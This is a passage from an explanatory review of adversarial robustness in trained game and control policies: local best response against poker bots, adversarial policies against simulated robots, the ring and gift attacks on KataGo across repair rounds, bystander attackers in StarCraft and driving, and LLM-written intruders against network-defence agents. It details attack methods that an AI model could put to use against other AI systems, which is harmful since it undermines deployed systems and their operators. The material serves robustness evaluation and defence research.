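Slumbot and Act1 had finished second and third in the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition. In matches among the top three programs, the margins were less than 24 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Against local best response, every program tested lost more than four times as much as it would have lost by folding every hand. Act1 lost less than Slumbot did, although Slumbot had beaten it in the competition. Lisý and Bowling did not test the winner, Baby Tartanian8, but expected it to be highly exploitable too.

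The competition could not reveal these losses because it only compared the entrants with each other. The top three all relied on the same simplifications, and none was built to find the others' mistakes. Lisý and Bowling traced most of the losses to the grouping of hands. The attacker could profit from this grouping with ordinary bets, as long as it evaluated its own cards exactly.

### When the poker attack fails

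Local best response is a crude attacker. With 56 bet sizes available in the last two rounds, it won 3763 from Slumbot. With the same bets available in all four rounds, it won only 763, because it bet heavily too early. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, use the term "hardness inversion" for cases where a policy looks more robust against an attacker with strictly more options, and treat it as a sign of an incomplete evaluation.

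Lisý and Bowling also tested a program that did not group hands but had been prepared for only four actions: fold, call, bet the size of the pot, or bet everything. Local best response lost 536 per hand when restricted to those actions, although an exact best response under the same restriction wins 90. With other bet sizes allowed, local best response won 2403. The program could therefore look unbeatable, nearly perfect or much worse than folding, depending on the attack method and the bet sizes allowed.

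Newer programs can withstand the 2016 attack. Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026, *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians for games*) trained a policy for four days by having it play against itself (self-play), with bets chosen from a continuous range. The policy played about evenly with the latest Slumbot over 900,000 hands, and local best response lost more than 1,600 per hand against it. This rules out the particular failure that Lisý and Bowling found. But the attack's result is only a lower bound on exploitability, which is never below zero, so a negative result doesn't show how exploitable the policy is.

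An evaluator can instead train the attacker. Timbers and colleagues replaced the poker-specific rules with a search guided by a neural network that learns to beat one fixed policy. In a simplified form of hold'em, their attacker found 99% of the exploitability of a player who acts at random, compared with 65% for local best response. Local best response did better against a player who always calls, finding 99% compared with the trained attacker's 69%, because it assumes that its opponent will always call. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes a similar test of Solly, a program for the bluffing game Liar's Poker. Trained attackers won about 1 unit per round, out of a possible 2, from an early version and about 0.25 from later ones.

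In a game without chance or hidden information, such as chess, exploitability is a poor measure of strength. A strong program that loses to one line of play is as exploitable as a program that always resigns. Timbers and colleagues therefore suggest also reporting how much training the attacker needs. Their attacker beat an early version of a chess program but never learned to beat later ones. They think it never won a game and so had no reward to learn from, in which case a winning line might still exist.

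### Winning without standing up

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues trained attackers for contests between simulated robots in MuJoCo. In *You Shall Not Pass*, a runner tries to get past a blocker. *Kick and Defend* is a penalty shootout, and in *Sumo* each robot tries to stay standing longer than the other. Researchers at OpenAI had trained the victim policies by self-play for at least 680 million time steps. Each robot observes its own joints and the positions of its opponent's joints.

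The attacker controls only its own body. It cannot see the victim's network, but it can play any number of games against a frozen copy, and its reward depends only on whether it wins. Gleave and colleagues trained it for 20 million time steps, which took about eight hours on four processor cores and was less than 3% of the victim's training. They justify freezing the victim by noting that developers of safety-critical systems usually stop changing a model once they have validated it.

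In *You Shall Not Pass*, an ordinary blocker stopped the runner in 47% of episodes, while the trained attacker stopped the runner in 86%. The attacker never stood up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched. In *Sumo*, a player who falls loses the match, so the attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of matches while trying to tackle the attacker. Against two other victims, the attacker won 62% and 45% of matches, fewer than the best ordinary opponents won.

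Gleave and colleagues also tested opponents that moved at random or lay limp, to see whether any strange behaviour would confuse the victims. These opponents won less than 1% of the time in *You Shall Not Pass* and *Sumo*, so strangeness alone does not explain the result there. In *Kick and Defend* they won 30% to 50% of the time, so part of the attacker's success in that contest may have required little skill.

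In a second test, Gleave and colleagues hid the attacker from its victim, the runner. They replaced the runner's view of the attacker with a fixed, typical starting position and changed nothing else.

| Opponent in *You Shall Not Pass* | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the runner that cannot see it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary blocker | 47% | 78% |
| Trained attacker | 86% | 1% |

Blinding the runner made it worse against an ordinary blocker but almost immune to the attacker. This shows that the attacker had won by changing what the runner saw rather than by physically blocking it. A later article, *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* (Gleave, 2020), compares the results to rock-paper-scissors because no version of the runner is best against every opponent. Self-play works best when policies can be ranked from weak to strong, which may be why it did not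 remove this weakness.

The attack did poorly when the *Sumo* contestants had the four-legged Ant body. Gleave and colleagues suggest that a victim is more vulnerable when the attacker controls more of its observations. The victim observes 24 numbers for the joint positions of a humanoid opponent, but only 15 for those of an Ant. The bodies also differ in other ways, including the number of legs, so this comparison does not isolate the cause.

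### Retraining the runner, then attacking again

Gleave and colleagues next trained the runner against its attacker for another 20 million time steps. The attacker's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. But a runner that trained only against the attacker lost its ability to play against an ordinary blocker. A second runner, which faced the attacker in half its episodes and an ordinary blocker in the other half, lost to the ordinary blocker 57% of the time, compared with 48% before the extra training.

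As with the repaired tank rule, this gain disappeared under a new attack. Gleave and colleagues trained new attackers against the two repaired runners, and these attackers won at least as often as the first one had. They also beat the original runner.

The new attackers instead tripped the runner while lying on the ground. Gleave takes this as a sign that the repaired policies are meaningfully more robust, since confusing them is no longer enough. But the repaired policies did not lose fewer races to a determined opponent, which is the owner's measure. Nor can we tell from one round of repair whether many rounds would work, which researchers have since tested on Go programs.

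Later attackers in the same contests have used better exploration or more detailed rewards. Zheng and colleagues' exploring attacker learned to intercept the runner and won 84% of the time. In *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025) had a language model write reward functions for the attacker, test them in short training runs and revise the best one. They also gave the attacker extra reward for interfering when a mistake by the victim would be especially damaging. Their attacker receives the victim's observations as well as its own.

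In *You Shall Not Pass*, Jiang and colleagues raised the attacker's success rate from 51% with a plain reward for winning to 85%. In a simulated motorway merge, they raised it from 33% to 60%. The 51% came from their rerun of the method used by Gleave and colleagues, who had reached 86% with the best of five attackers. The newer methods therefore did not beat the best original result. The gap between 51% and 86% for the same basic method is another sign that the search for an attacker is unreliable.

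### Should access match the world?

Gleave and colleagues let the attacker control only its own body, for the sake of realism. Other drivers can influence what a self-driving car's camera records, but they cannot add noise to chosen pixels or make a building disappear. A trader can send orders to an exchange but cannot change the record of other people's orders. The argument is that if few real attackers can edit sensor readings, tests that let them do so measure the wrong thing.

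Gilmer and colleagues had made a more general version of this argument about image classifiers. They argued that a security test should represent an attacker who has a goal and will choose the easiest way to reach it. Researchers who study a set of rules for the attacker should therefore name at least one convincing situation in which those rules apply. They looked for a real product whose attacker would need to make changes too small for a human to notice, and found no compelling case.

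Researchers often imagine an attacker who adds a subtle pattern to a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. This takes expertise and may not work on a real car, whereas anyone can knock the sign over or put a bag over it. Similarly, people who stream a boxing match illegally can visibly crop the picture to evade a copyright filter, since their viewers don't mind.

A realistic attacker is not always a weaker one, since in most of these examples the attacker can make much larger changes than a perturbation budget would allow. An evaluator who rules out edited sensor readings should therefore add to the test whatever the attacker could do instead. Editing readings is also realistic for some systems, such as an industrial plant whose network the attacker has entered.

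A tester who assumes the attacker has too little access can also miss a large weakness. An opponent could win only 90 thousandths per hand from the poker program prepared for four actions if it kept to those actions, but at least 2403 if it used other legal bets. The runner had a respectable record against skilled blockers and almost never lost to limp ones, so a tester who considered only those two kinds of opponent would have missed the attack, which the rules also allowed.

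Not every kind of access is equally relevant. A policy that fails when someone edits its readings may be safe from an attacker who can only move nearby. But an evaluator who excludes a kind of access should have a reason based on the system, such as a physical barrier, and not just expect that nobody would use it. The evaluator also has to consider how the attacker could prepare. Gleave and colleagues' attacker has realistic access during the contest, but it first practises for 20 million time steps against an exact copy of its victim. Such practice is plausible if the victim is a product anyone can buy, and much less so if it never leaves its owner's building.

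### Attacks by uninvolved third parties

Even assuming that the attacker is the victim's opponent can be too narrow. Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained bystanders to make other agents fail. In the strategy game StarCraft II, the attackers were neutral units that took no part in the battle, and in a driving simulator they were other cars on the road.

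These attackers see only part of the scene and do not know the victims' rewards. They learn the outcome and the victims' condition only at the end of an episode, so it is hard to tell which of their actions helped. Peng and colleagues therefore trained a network with a memory to estimate a reward for every time step from the attackers' partial view. Training adjusted the network until its estimates for an episode added up to a score based on the final outcome.

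In four StarCraft scenarios, the victims' win rate fell from at least 95% to at most 10%. Three attacking cars reduced the victims' success rate from 100% to 12% on a simulated motorway and from 72% to 28% at a junction. Partial observation therefore gave the victims little protection. However, a car can cause a failure by blocking the road. Unlike the test with the blinded runner, success rates alone do not show whether a victim was blocked or confused.

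The attackers also needed many training episodes. In a StarCraft battle between two teams of eight, training took about 2 million episodes, compared with 18 million using an older type of reward. Nobody could run that many episodes on a real road, so the threat depends on the attacker having a good simulator and a copy of the victims' policy.

Peng and colleagues then tried three defences. Simple retraining exposes the victims to a fixed group of attackers. CAMP is a noise-based defence against tampering with the environment. PATROL is a form of adversarial retraining meant to balance resisting attack with doing the original task well.

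| Setting and defence | Success with no attack | Success under attack |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft team battle, no defence | 95% | 0% |
| StarCraft team battle, simple retraining | 35% | 80% |
| StarCraft duel, no defence | 100% | 4% |
| StarCraft duel, CAMP | 100% | 6% |
| StarCraft duel, PATROL | 98% | 82% |
| StarCraft duel, PATROL, new attack | 98% | 38% |
| Road junction, no defence | 72% | 28% |
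| Road junction, CAMP | 82% | 44% |

Simple retraining worked against the attackers used in training but ruined the victims' performance when nobody attacked. CAMP made almost no difference in the duel, where the attackers did not tamper with anything it protects.

PATROL was the only defence that held up against the original attack without a large loss in normal play. According to Peng and colleagues, this required a zero-sum contest between one victim and one attacker, and a defender who knew the attacker's agent in advance, conditions they consider unrealistic in an open environment. When they changed the number of attackers and retrained them, the victim's success rate fell from 82% to 38%. Because they made both changes together, it is unclear which contributed more to the drop. The rate was still far above the 4% without a defence, so PATROL may have kept some of its benefit against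 new attackers.

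## Go programs attacked, repaired and attacked again

Gleave and colleagues repaired their simulated runner once before attacking it again. The Go program KataGo has gone through many more rounds of attack and repair. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers kept training new attackers against it, while they and KataGo's developer, David Wu, kept retraining it to resist those attackers.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 points. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The Go program KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search uses the network to look ahead before each move. *Beyond the Board* (2024) measures the amount of search by the visit count, the number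 of moves the program evaluates.

### An attacker with its own copy of the program

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023), the attacker can only place a stone or pass during a game, like any other player. Before the game, it can practise without limit against a frozen copy of KataGo. It has grey-box access, meaning it can run KataGo's network on any board position and read the output, but cannot see the parameters. A real attacker could also see the parameters, because they are public.

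Wang and colleagues set no limit on how much computation the attacker could use, but they counted it, because an attacker trained for longer than KataGo could win simply by being a better Go program. They were looking for a cycle like the one in rock-paper-scissors, in which the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats human players, and human players beat the attacker.

The attacker trains by playing against KataGo and learns only from its own moves. When it looks ahead, it uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It starts against early, weak versions of KataGo. Each time it wins often enough, it moves on to a harder opponent, first to stronger versions and then to versions with more search.

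### A passing trick, then a ring of stones

The first successful attacker exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. It left a few stones scattered in areas that KataGo otherwise controlled. KataGo passed as if these areas were secure, the attacker passed too, and KataGo lost the territory because the computer rules in use did not award it areas that still contained the attacker's stones. This attacker was trained with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. It stopped working once KataGo searched with 32 visits per move.

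Wang and colleagues fixed this with a hand-written rule that stops KataGo from passing while it still has useful moves. The attacker then lost all 1,000 test games. But the ban created a new weakness. In some positions, whoever plays next in a shared area loses stones there, so the right move is to pass. Another attacker learned to set up such positions and beat the repaired program, though it lost to the original.

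Training from scratch against the repaired program produced a much more serious attack, which *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, describes in stages:

1. The attacker builds a group of stones and lets KataGo surround it.
2. KataGo's surrounding stones join up into a ring.
3. The attacker surrounds the ring from outside.
4. The attacker fills the last empty points next to the ring and captures all of it, which usually decides the game.

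KataGo has many chances to save the ring, for example by capturing the stones inside it first. But its estimate of its own chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often collapses only one move before the capture. The attack also works on the original program without the passing ban:

| KataGo's search per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
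| 4,096 visits | 97% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays like a weak professional without search and better than any human with more than 128 visits. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer, so although more search helps, nobody could use enough of it to stop this attack. Yet the attacker loses to amateurs at ordinary Go.

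Training the attacker took about a million games and 2,223 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one day of computation on a single Nvidia V100 graphics processor). Wang and colleagues estimated this at 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, and a later estimate is 10%. An earlier version of the attacker, trained with about half as much compute, won 94% of games against the repaired program at 4,096 visits.

### Other programs and human attackers

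Wang and colleagues also tested the attacker against two other strong programs it had never played. It won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but a player this weak should not win any games against them.

People had more success. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and then used the ring attack without computer help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and won even after giving it a nine-stone head start. He also beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits. Other players have since beaten several more programs the same way, including FineArt, whose code is not public.

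Finding the attack took a copy of KataGo and a million practice games, but an attacker can use it without either. Someone can develop an attack on a public program and use it against a private one with a similar weakness. The threat model must therefore include attacks developed on other programs, even when the operator keeps its program secret and limits the number of games per user.

KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals used it for practice and analysis. Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited these weaknesses before them. Years of use by strong players had not been an adequate test, probably because they had no reason to try moves that looked bad.

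### Three defences

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2025) tested three ways to remove the weakness. For each defence, the table compares the original ring attacker with the strongest attacker that adapted to that defence. The adapted attackers' win rates are all at 65,536 visits.

| Defence | Original attacker wins | Adapted attacker wins | Adapted attacker's training (GPU-days) | Defended program's training (GPU-days) |
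|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on attack positions | 0% | 56% | 3,671, of which 293 against this version | 41,511 |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | A few percent at most | 42% | 7,337, of which 5,114 in the nine rounds | 28,296, including the practice attackers |
| Different network architecture | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% | 2,632, of which 409 against this program | 563 |

Tseng and colleagues also give higher win rates of 92% and 90% for the first two defences, but do not state how much search the program used.

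### Training on attack positions

In December 2022, KataGo's developer set 0.08% of the program's self-play games to start from positions in which a ring attack was under way. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as online players found other versions of the attack.

According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, by May 2023 KataGo won 94.1% of 2,000 games against the original attacker even without search. With 32 visits, it won all 50 games. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the retrained versions, and the attacker won again with a slightly different ring. Tseng and colleagues repeated this twice more, each time starting from the May 2023 attacker.

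| KataGo version | New attacker's win rate | Extra training |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 47% at 4,096 visits | 1,155 GPU-days |
| December 2023 | 65% at 4,096 visits | 1,098 GPU-days |
| May 2024 | 56% at 65,536 visits | 293 GPU-days |

A separate attacker found a weakness unrelated to rings. It led the December 2023 version to give away two stones in a position where the program would normally capture one back. But the attacker had arranged the stones so that the recapture would repeat an earlier board position, which the rules of Go forbid. This "gift" attack won 91% of games when the program used 512 visits, already enough for it to play well above human strength. The attack's win rate fell sharply beyond 1,024 visits.

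Pelrine copied these attacks too. He needed more than 20 attempts to win at 512 visits with the ring that had beaten the December 2023 version. The larger ring developed against the May 2024 version was easier, and he used it to beat the December version on his third attempt, at 4,096 visits. The gift attack worked for him only against KataGo without search.

### Nine rounds of attack and repair

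A single round of repair may fail only because the program has seen too few attacks. Tseng and colleagues therefore started from the 2022 version of KataGo and alternated between repairing it and attacking it. In each round, the program played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself. Then the attacker trained against the repaired program.

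Each repaired program soon won more than 95% of its games against the latest attacker at 256 visits. It also beat the earlier attackers, because its training data still included games against all of them. The repairs made the program slightly weaker in normal play. At 4,096 visits, the final program was rated 107 points below the original, so it would be expected to win about 35% of games against it.

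In rounds five, six and eight, the new attacker did poorly whenever the program had at least 16 visits, probably because the attacker got stuck during training and not because the program had become safer. The ninth attacker, which trained for longer than most, beat all nine repaired programs at 4,096 visits. An evaluator who stopped after round five, six or eight might have concluded that the repair had worked.

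Tseng and colleagues also trained two attackers against the final program without using any of the intermediate versions. These attackers won 81% and 91% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% and 5% at 4,096. The nine rounds had therefore made the program harder to attack, at least for attackers trained without the intermediate versions. This is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because an attacker's progress during training is hard to predict. The original ring attacker made little progress for several hundred GPU-days and then improved abruptly.

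The contest's ninth attacker also won 36% of games at 4,096 visits against KataGo's official December 2023 version, which it had never played.

### A different network architecture

KataGo's network is convolutional: each layer combines information from neighbouring points, so information from the far side of a large group must pass through many layers. KataGo's developer suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that this rule might fail on large rings. Tseng and colleagues tested this idea by training a Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can directly combine information from distant parts of the board.

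The new program reached the level of top human players and won two of three games against professionals. It still lost 2.5% of games to the original ring attacker, which it had never played before. Further training raised the attacker's win rate to 78%, at 128 times as much search.

A test by Tseng and colleagues isolates the closed ring as the cause of the program's error. In a position on an 11 by 11 board, black is winning because it is about to capture white's ring, but the program gives white a 79.9% chance of winning at 512 visits. When they swapped a single stone so that the ring was no longer closed, the estimate fell to 1.7%, which is about right.

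The convolutional design is therefore not the only cause of the weakness, although a much deeper transformer might still avoid it. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is a cause. A program that plays only against copies of itself may never face an opponent that builds rings on purpose, so it may not learn to judge them.

### Learning one ring or all rings

Wu and the researchers wanted KataGo to learn to defend rings in general. A beginner can learn this from a short explanation, and Tseng and colleagues estimate that an amateur can defend against their attacks almost every time. The ring attackers differ mainly in the ring's size and position and the stones inside it. These differences hardly matter to a human defender, but after each repair, such a change was enough to beat KataGo again.

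KataGo had learned only to resist the attackers in its training data and some others like them. A test against the original attacker cannot show this, because a program that can defend any ring and one that can defend only familiar rings would both score close to 100%. Testing against a newly trained attacker can distinguish the two programs.

The altered rings are a more worrying result than the gift attack. They are new attacks of a type that KataGo's developers had trained it against for more than a year, yet it still did not become reliable against them. The gift attack is a new type that exploits an unrelated mistake, which nobody would expect training against rings to prevent.

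Searching further ahead did not make up for the gap either. Against the strongest attackers, KataGo needs more search to win than it needs to beat a copy of itself with 512 visits.

### Attack cost as a measure of robustness

All three defences made successful attacks more expensive, so it is tempting to measure robustness by the cost of the cheapest attack. Tseng and colleagues define such a measure, which can be written as

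C(π, q) = min cost(a), over all attackers a that win at least a share q of their games against π.

Here cost(a) is the compute needed to train attacker a. The attacker is not allowed to use more compute per move than the program does. A high C would mean that only an attacker with a lot of compute for training can succeed.

Evaluators can find only an upper bound on C, because somebody else may be able to train an attacker with less. For q = 50%, C is at most the amount of training the program itself needed, since a copy wins half its games against the original. If the attacker can see the parameters, C is zero for q = 50%, because copying the program requires no training. KataGo's parameters are public, so C is informative about KataGo only if the attacker has to win more than half its games or is not allowed to copy the program.

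The measured amount of computation needed for an attack has also varied. Wang and colleagues thought that training KataGo much more on attack positions might make exploiting it require too much computation to be practical. But the last attack on KataGo's official versions needed only about a quarter as much extra training as the one before it, and it succeeded against 16 times as much search. Tseng and colleagues attributed this to a slow training schedule and bad luck in the earlier attack, not to a weaker program.

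*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) found a related problem outside Go. It tested six defences against 432 versions of PA-AD with different training settings. PA-AD is the attack on simulated robots that uses the policy's parameters. The settings that worked best against one defence were rarely the best against another. A defence can therefore look hard to attack only because the evaluator reused settings that worked well against a different one.

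The adapted attacker used more compute than KataGo's repair did, though less than a tenth as much as KataGo's whole training up to May 2024. Most of that training taught KataGo to play Go. The repair consisted of games from attack positions, which made up at most a few tenths of a percent of the training, probably less than 100 GPU-days since 2022. The nine rounds allow a more direct comparison, since training the attackers took 5,114 GPU-days and the repairs took only 282.

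An attacker also has to be trained from scratch only once. Later attackers can start from the published ones, as the ring attacker against the May 2024 version did, and a human can copy the strategy without training a program. Better search methods may further reduce the computation needed to find an attack. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a study of several kinds of trained agent, presents MADRID, which looks for situations where a policy fails without training an attacker. If such a method worked on Go, the measured computation would fall even though KataGo had not changed.

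Measuring the resources an attack requires is still useful for comparing two versions of a program under the same attack method, or when the operator knows that likely attackers have few resources and no earlier attack to build on. An evaluator should report this measurement with the win rate, the amount of search, the attacker's starting point and the number of training settings tried.

### Is a frozen target fair?

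Like Gleave and colleagues, Wang and colleagues froze their victim because developers commonly do not update a model after deploying it. But KataGo's developer keeps releasing new versions, so an attacker may have less time than this assumption suggests.

Updating a program can stop a particular attacker that beat an earlier version. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from the ring and gift attacks on the December version to the program's training. By May, the ring attacker's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits, and the gift attacker's had fallen from 91% to zero at 512 visits.

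Updates that did not include the new attack gave much less protection, so changing the program regularly is not a defence in itself. The same ring attacker had trained on a series of KataGo versions released between August and December 2023, switching to newer ones as it went. It kept beating later versions with the same architecture until KataGo's training included the attacker's positions.

An attacker can also retrain quickly. The May 2024 attack took 293 GPU-days, which 100 GPUs could complete in about three days if the work divides evenly. An attacker with that much hardware could keep up with monthly updates. People who keep using an old version have a frozen program even if the developer releases updates.

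Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update the program while an attacker is still learning to beat it. This could work for a program that runs only on its operator's servers, where the operator can see the failed attempts. It would not help against someone who practises on a downloaded copy, because the operator sees nothing until the attacker uses the finished attack. For a public program, an evaluator can reasonably freeze each version while training an attacker against it, as long as they repeat the test after every update.

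The newest KataGo version in these tests dates from May 2024. Tseng and colleagues did not attack the larger networks that KataGo began releasing that month, so their results don't show whether those networks have the same weakness. They think a full repair may be possible, because defending against any fixed attack takes little compute. It would require either a much faster way to produce varied attacks to train on, or a training method that lets a program learn from a few examples to defend every ring.

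## Network-defence agents tested against scripted intruders

The researchers who attacked KataGo trained new opponents against it after every repair. Most policies that defend computer networks have faced an easier opponent in both training and testing, an intruder that follows a fixed script. In 2026, two groups replaced the script with intruders designed to do more damage, and the scores of leading defenders fell sharply. One group also found that the scores are less reliable than they look.

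### The CAGE simulators

A policy cannot learn network defence by trial and error on a company's live systems, so researchers use simulators. The best known come from the CAGE challenges, competitions built on a simulator called CybORG. At each time step, the defender sees a partial and sometimes misleading picture of the network and chooses an action, such as examining a computer, removing a malicious process, setting up a decoy or restoring a machine from a clean copy. The intruder explores the network, takes over machines and tries to disrupt services.

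*Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (Foley and Highnam, 2024) describes the rules of the first challenge, which the paper's defender won. The score consists almost entirely of penalties, so the best possible result is zero. The defender loses 0.1 points for each step that the intruder has full control of an ordinary computer, and 1 point for each step that it has full control of a server. The defender also loses 10 points for each step that the most important server is disrupted, and 1 point for each restoration. For example, if the intruder has full control of a server for five steps before the defender restores it, the defender loses 6 points.

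The early challenges use two main scripts. The B-line intruder is given the layout of the network and heads straight for the most important server. The Meander intruder starts without the layout and works through the network one section at a time. Both begin on a machine that the defender cannot clean, so they can always try again within the episode.

Foley and Highnam call these intruders advanced persistent threats. An attacker of this kind, as NIST defines it, adapts to the defender's efforts. The scripts are persistent only in that they act at every step. They respond to what they find on the network, but nobody has optimised them against a particular defender, so they are static attacks.

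CAGE 4, from 2024, is larger. Five defending agents each protect part of a network whose machines vary between 500-step episodes. The defenders lose points when simulated users cannot work or reach a service, and when the intruder disrupts operations. The standard intruder records its progress on each machine and picks its next action from a fixed table of probabilities. Against this script, a defender that does nothing scores about −6,593.

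### Training on one intruder and meeting another

A small experiment in *SoK* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2026) shows the difference between facing known and unknown attackers. The researchers used MiniCAGE, a fast 13-machine copy of the second challenge, to train defenders against B-line, Meander, or a mixture of the two. They then tested each defender against both intruders.

| Trained against | Score against B-line | Score against Meander | Score against a mixture |
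|---|---|---|---|
| B-line | −19.0 | −104.1 | −61.4 |
| Meander | −79.0 | −61.0 | −70.2 |
| Both | −40.2 | −79.2 | −60.2 |

The defender trained on B-line loses more than five times as many points against Meander as against B-line, although the network is the same and Meander starts with less knowledge. An evaluator who tested only against B-line would have reported −19.0 and had no reason to suspect a problem.

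In this experiment, training on both intruders mostly traded performance against B-line for performance against Meander. The defender's score against Meander improves from −104.1 to −79.2, while its score against B-line falls from −19.0 to −40.2. Against the mixture, it does about as well as the defender trained on B-line alone, with a difference well within the uncertainty of the results. Its worst score is also no better than that of the defender trained on Meander alone.

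McFadden and colleagues also changed who moves first. A defender trained to move first scored −17.2 when it did so and −72.7 when the intruder moved first. Training with the intruder moving first avoided most of this loss, with scores of −15.8 and −21.0 respectively. Real intruders don't take turns, so a threat model for a network defender should state how quickly the intruder can act as well as what it can do.

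The same paper surveys 66 studies from 2018 to 2025 that apply deep reinforcement learning to security. Of these, 23 (34.9%) did not account for changes in the security task over time, and another 13 did so only partly. The most common omission was to treat other actors as fixed, for example by assuming an attacker who never changes strategy. There were other omissions too, so the 34.9% is not the share of studies with a fixed attacker. Only seven of the 66 studies are about autonomous network defence, and the survey excludes systems with several defending agents, such as those in CAGE 4.

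Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026) write that network-defence simulators have converged on using one or more intruders with fixed strategies. Their paper, *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, reports on a workshop of 25 specialists held in November 2025.

### An intruder that does nothing half the time

One way to handle several known intruders is to train a specialist for each and add a controller that chooses between them. Foley and Highnam's winning defender works this way. Their B-line specialist scored −10.80 against B-line but −61.05 against Meander. Their Meander specialist scored −7.06 against Meander but −38.52 against B-line. With the controller choosing a specialist at every step, the defender scored −11.01 against B-line and −5.84 against Meander, about as well as the matching specialist did against each.

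This works as long as the intruder is B-line or Meander. King, Bowman and Huang (2025), in *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested a leading defender from the second challenge that also chooses between a B-line specialist and a Meander specialist. They created two new intruders by making B-line and Meander skip their turn at random half the time. The new intruders had no new abilities and were just slower, much as a human attacker would be slower than an automated one.

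In the worst case, the defender's loss grew by 1,982%, to about 21 times its usual size. The defender chose the specialist for B-line when it was facing the slow Meander. The intruder had become less capable, but it no longer resembled the one the defender had trained against.

King and colleagues' own defender did about as well as before against the slow Meander, and better against the slow B-line. They credit its design, which represents the network as a graph of connected machines instead of a fixed list. It may also have done well because it uses a single policy trained on both intruders, so it can't choose the wrong specialist. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. No one designed the slow intruders to beat this defender, so its score against them is only an upper bound on its worst-case score.

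King and colleagues entered a defender of the same design in CAGE 4 under the name KEEP. It finished fifth, the highest place for a defender not based on hand-written rules. It has since become a standard comparison for other defenders, partly because none of the four teams that placed above it released their code.

### Trident: a language model that writes intruder strategies

Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues (2026), in *TRIDENT*, optimised the intruder. Their system, published in August 2026, uses three language models, of which only the second is trained:

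1. A summariser condenses the log of an earlier intrusion.
2. A planner with 7 billion parameters reads the summary and proposes a strategy.
3. A coder turns the strategy into a program, with up to three attempts to repair errors.

The program then controls the intruder for a complete episode without calling the language models, which reduces the computation needed. In CAGE 4, the program changes how the standard script chooses targets and actions and how it uses what it observes, but the script still carries out each action.

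The planner learns by comparison. It writes eight strategies for the same summary, and the simulator runs each of them against the defender. If strategy i earns reward r_i, its advantage is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the eight rewards) / (standard deviation of the eight rewards).

Training makes strategies with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

This intruder has black-box access, and a program that tries to read hidden information from the simulator receives a large penalty. But the planner can train against a frozen copy of the defender and receives a log of what happened. For CAGE 4, Masukawa and colleagues trained a separate planner against each defender for 2,400 episodes on three graphics processors.

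The planner's reward is based on the intruder's logged successes and failures, not on the defender's score. In CAGE 4, the reward and the defender's score were strongly negatively correlated (−0.87 to −0.94). In CyberWheel, a second simulator, they initially were not. The defender there earns points when the intruder attacks a decoy, and at first the intruder was rewarded for this too, so it learned to attack decoys repeatedly and both sides' scores rose. Masukawa and colleagues had to add a penalty for touching decoys to make the intruder's reward match its goal.

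They compared the trained planner with the standard script, two untrained planners, and an intruder trained with PPO, the algorithm that researchers also use to train attackers of simulated robots. The table shows the defenders' average scores. HMARL3 and HMARL4 are versions of H-MARL, which divides defence into subtasks, and MARL is a simpler team of learned defenders.

| Intruder | KEEP | HMARL3 | HMARL4 | MARL | CyberWheel defender |
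|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard script | −202 | −133 | −941 | −171 | 4,575 |
| PPO intruder | −311 | −272 | −315 | −262 | −66 |
| GPT-4o as planner, untrained | −351 | −192 | −845 | −324 | 1,919 |
| 7-billion-parameter planner, untrained | −499 | −598 | −1,701 | −436 | 2,108 |
| 7-billion-parameter planner, trained | −2,084 | −850 | −2,242 | −1,717 | 36 |

The trained planner did the most damage to all four CAGE 4 defenders. Masukawa and colleagues report an average loss of 628%, but that figure depends heavily on how well each defender did against the scripted intruder. HMARL4 lost about 1,300 points and HMARL3 about 720, but HMARL4's percentage loss was smaller (138%, compared with 541%) because it was already doing badly against the script.

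The small untrained planner did more damage to every CAGE 4 defender than GPT-4o did. Masukawa and colleagues attribute this partly to their prompts, which they wrote around the small model. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, so the comparison is weak evidence of what current models could do in the same role.

The CyberWheel defender earns points when the intruder attacks decoys, so an intruder that avoids them would lower the defender's score without necessarily damaging more servers. We therefore can't tell from a score near zero alone how much real damage the intruder did.

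### A trained intruder that did less damage than the script

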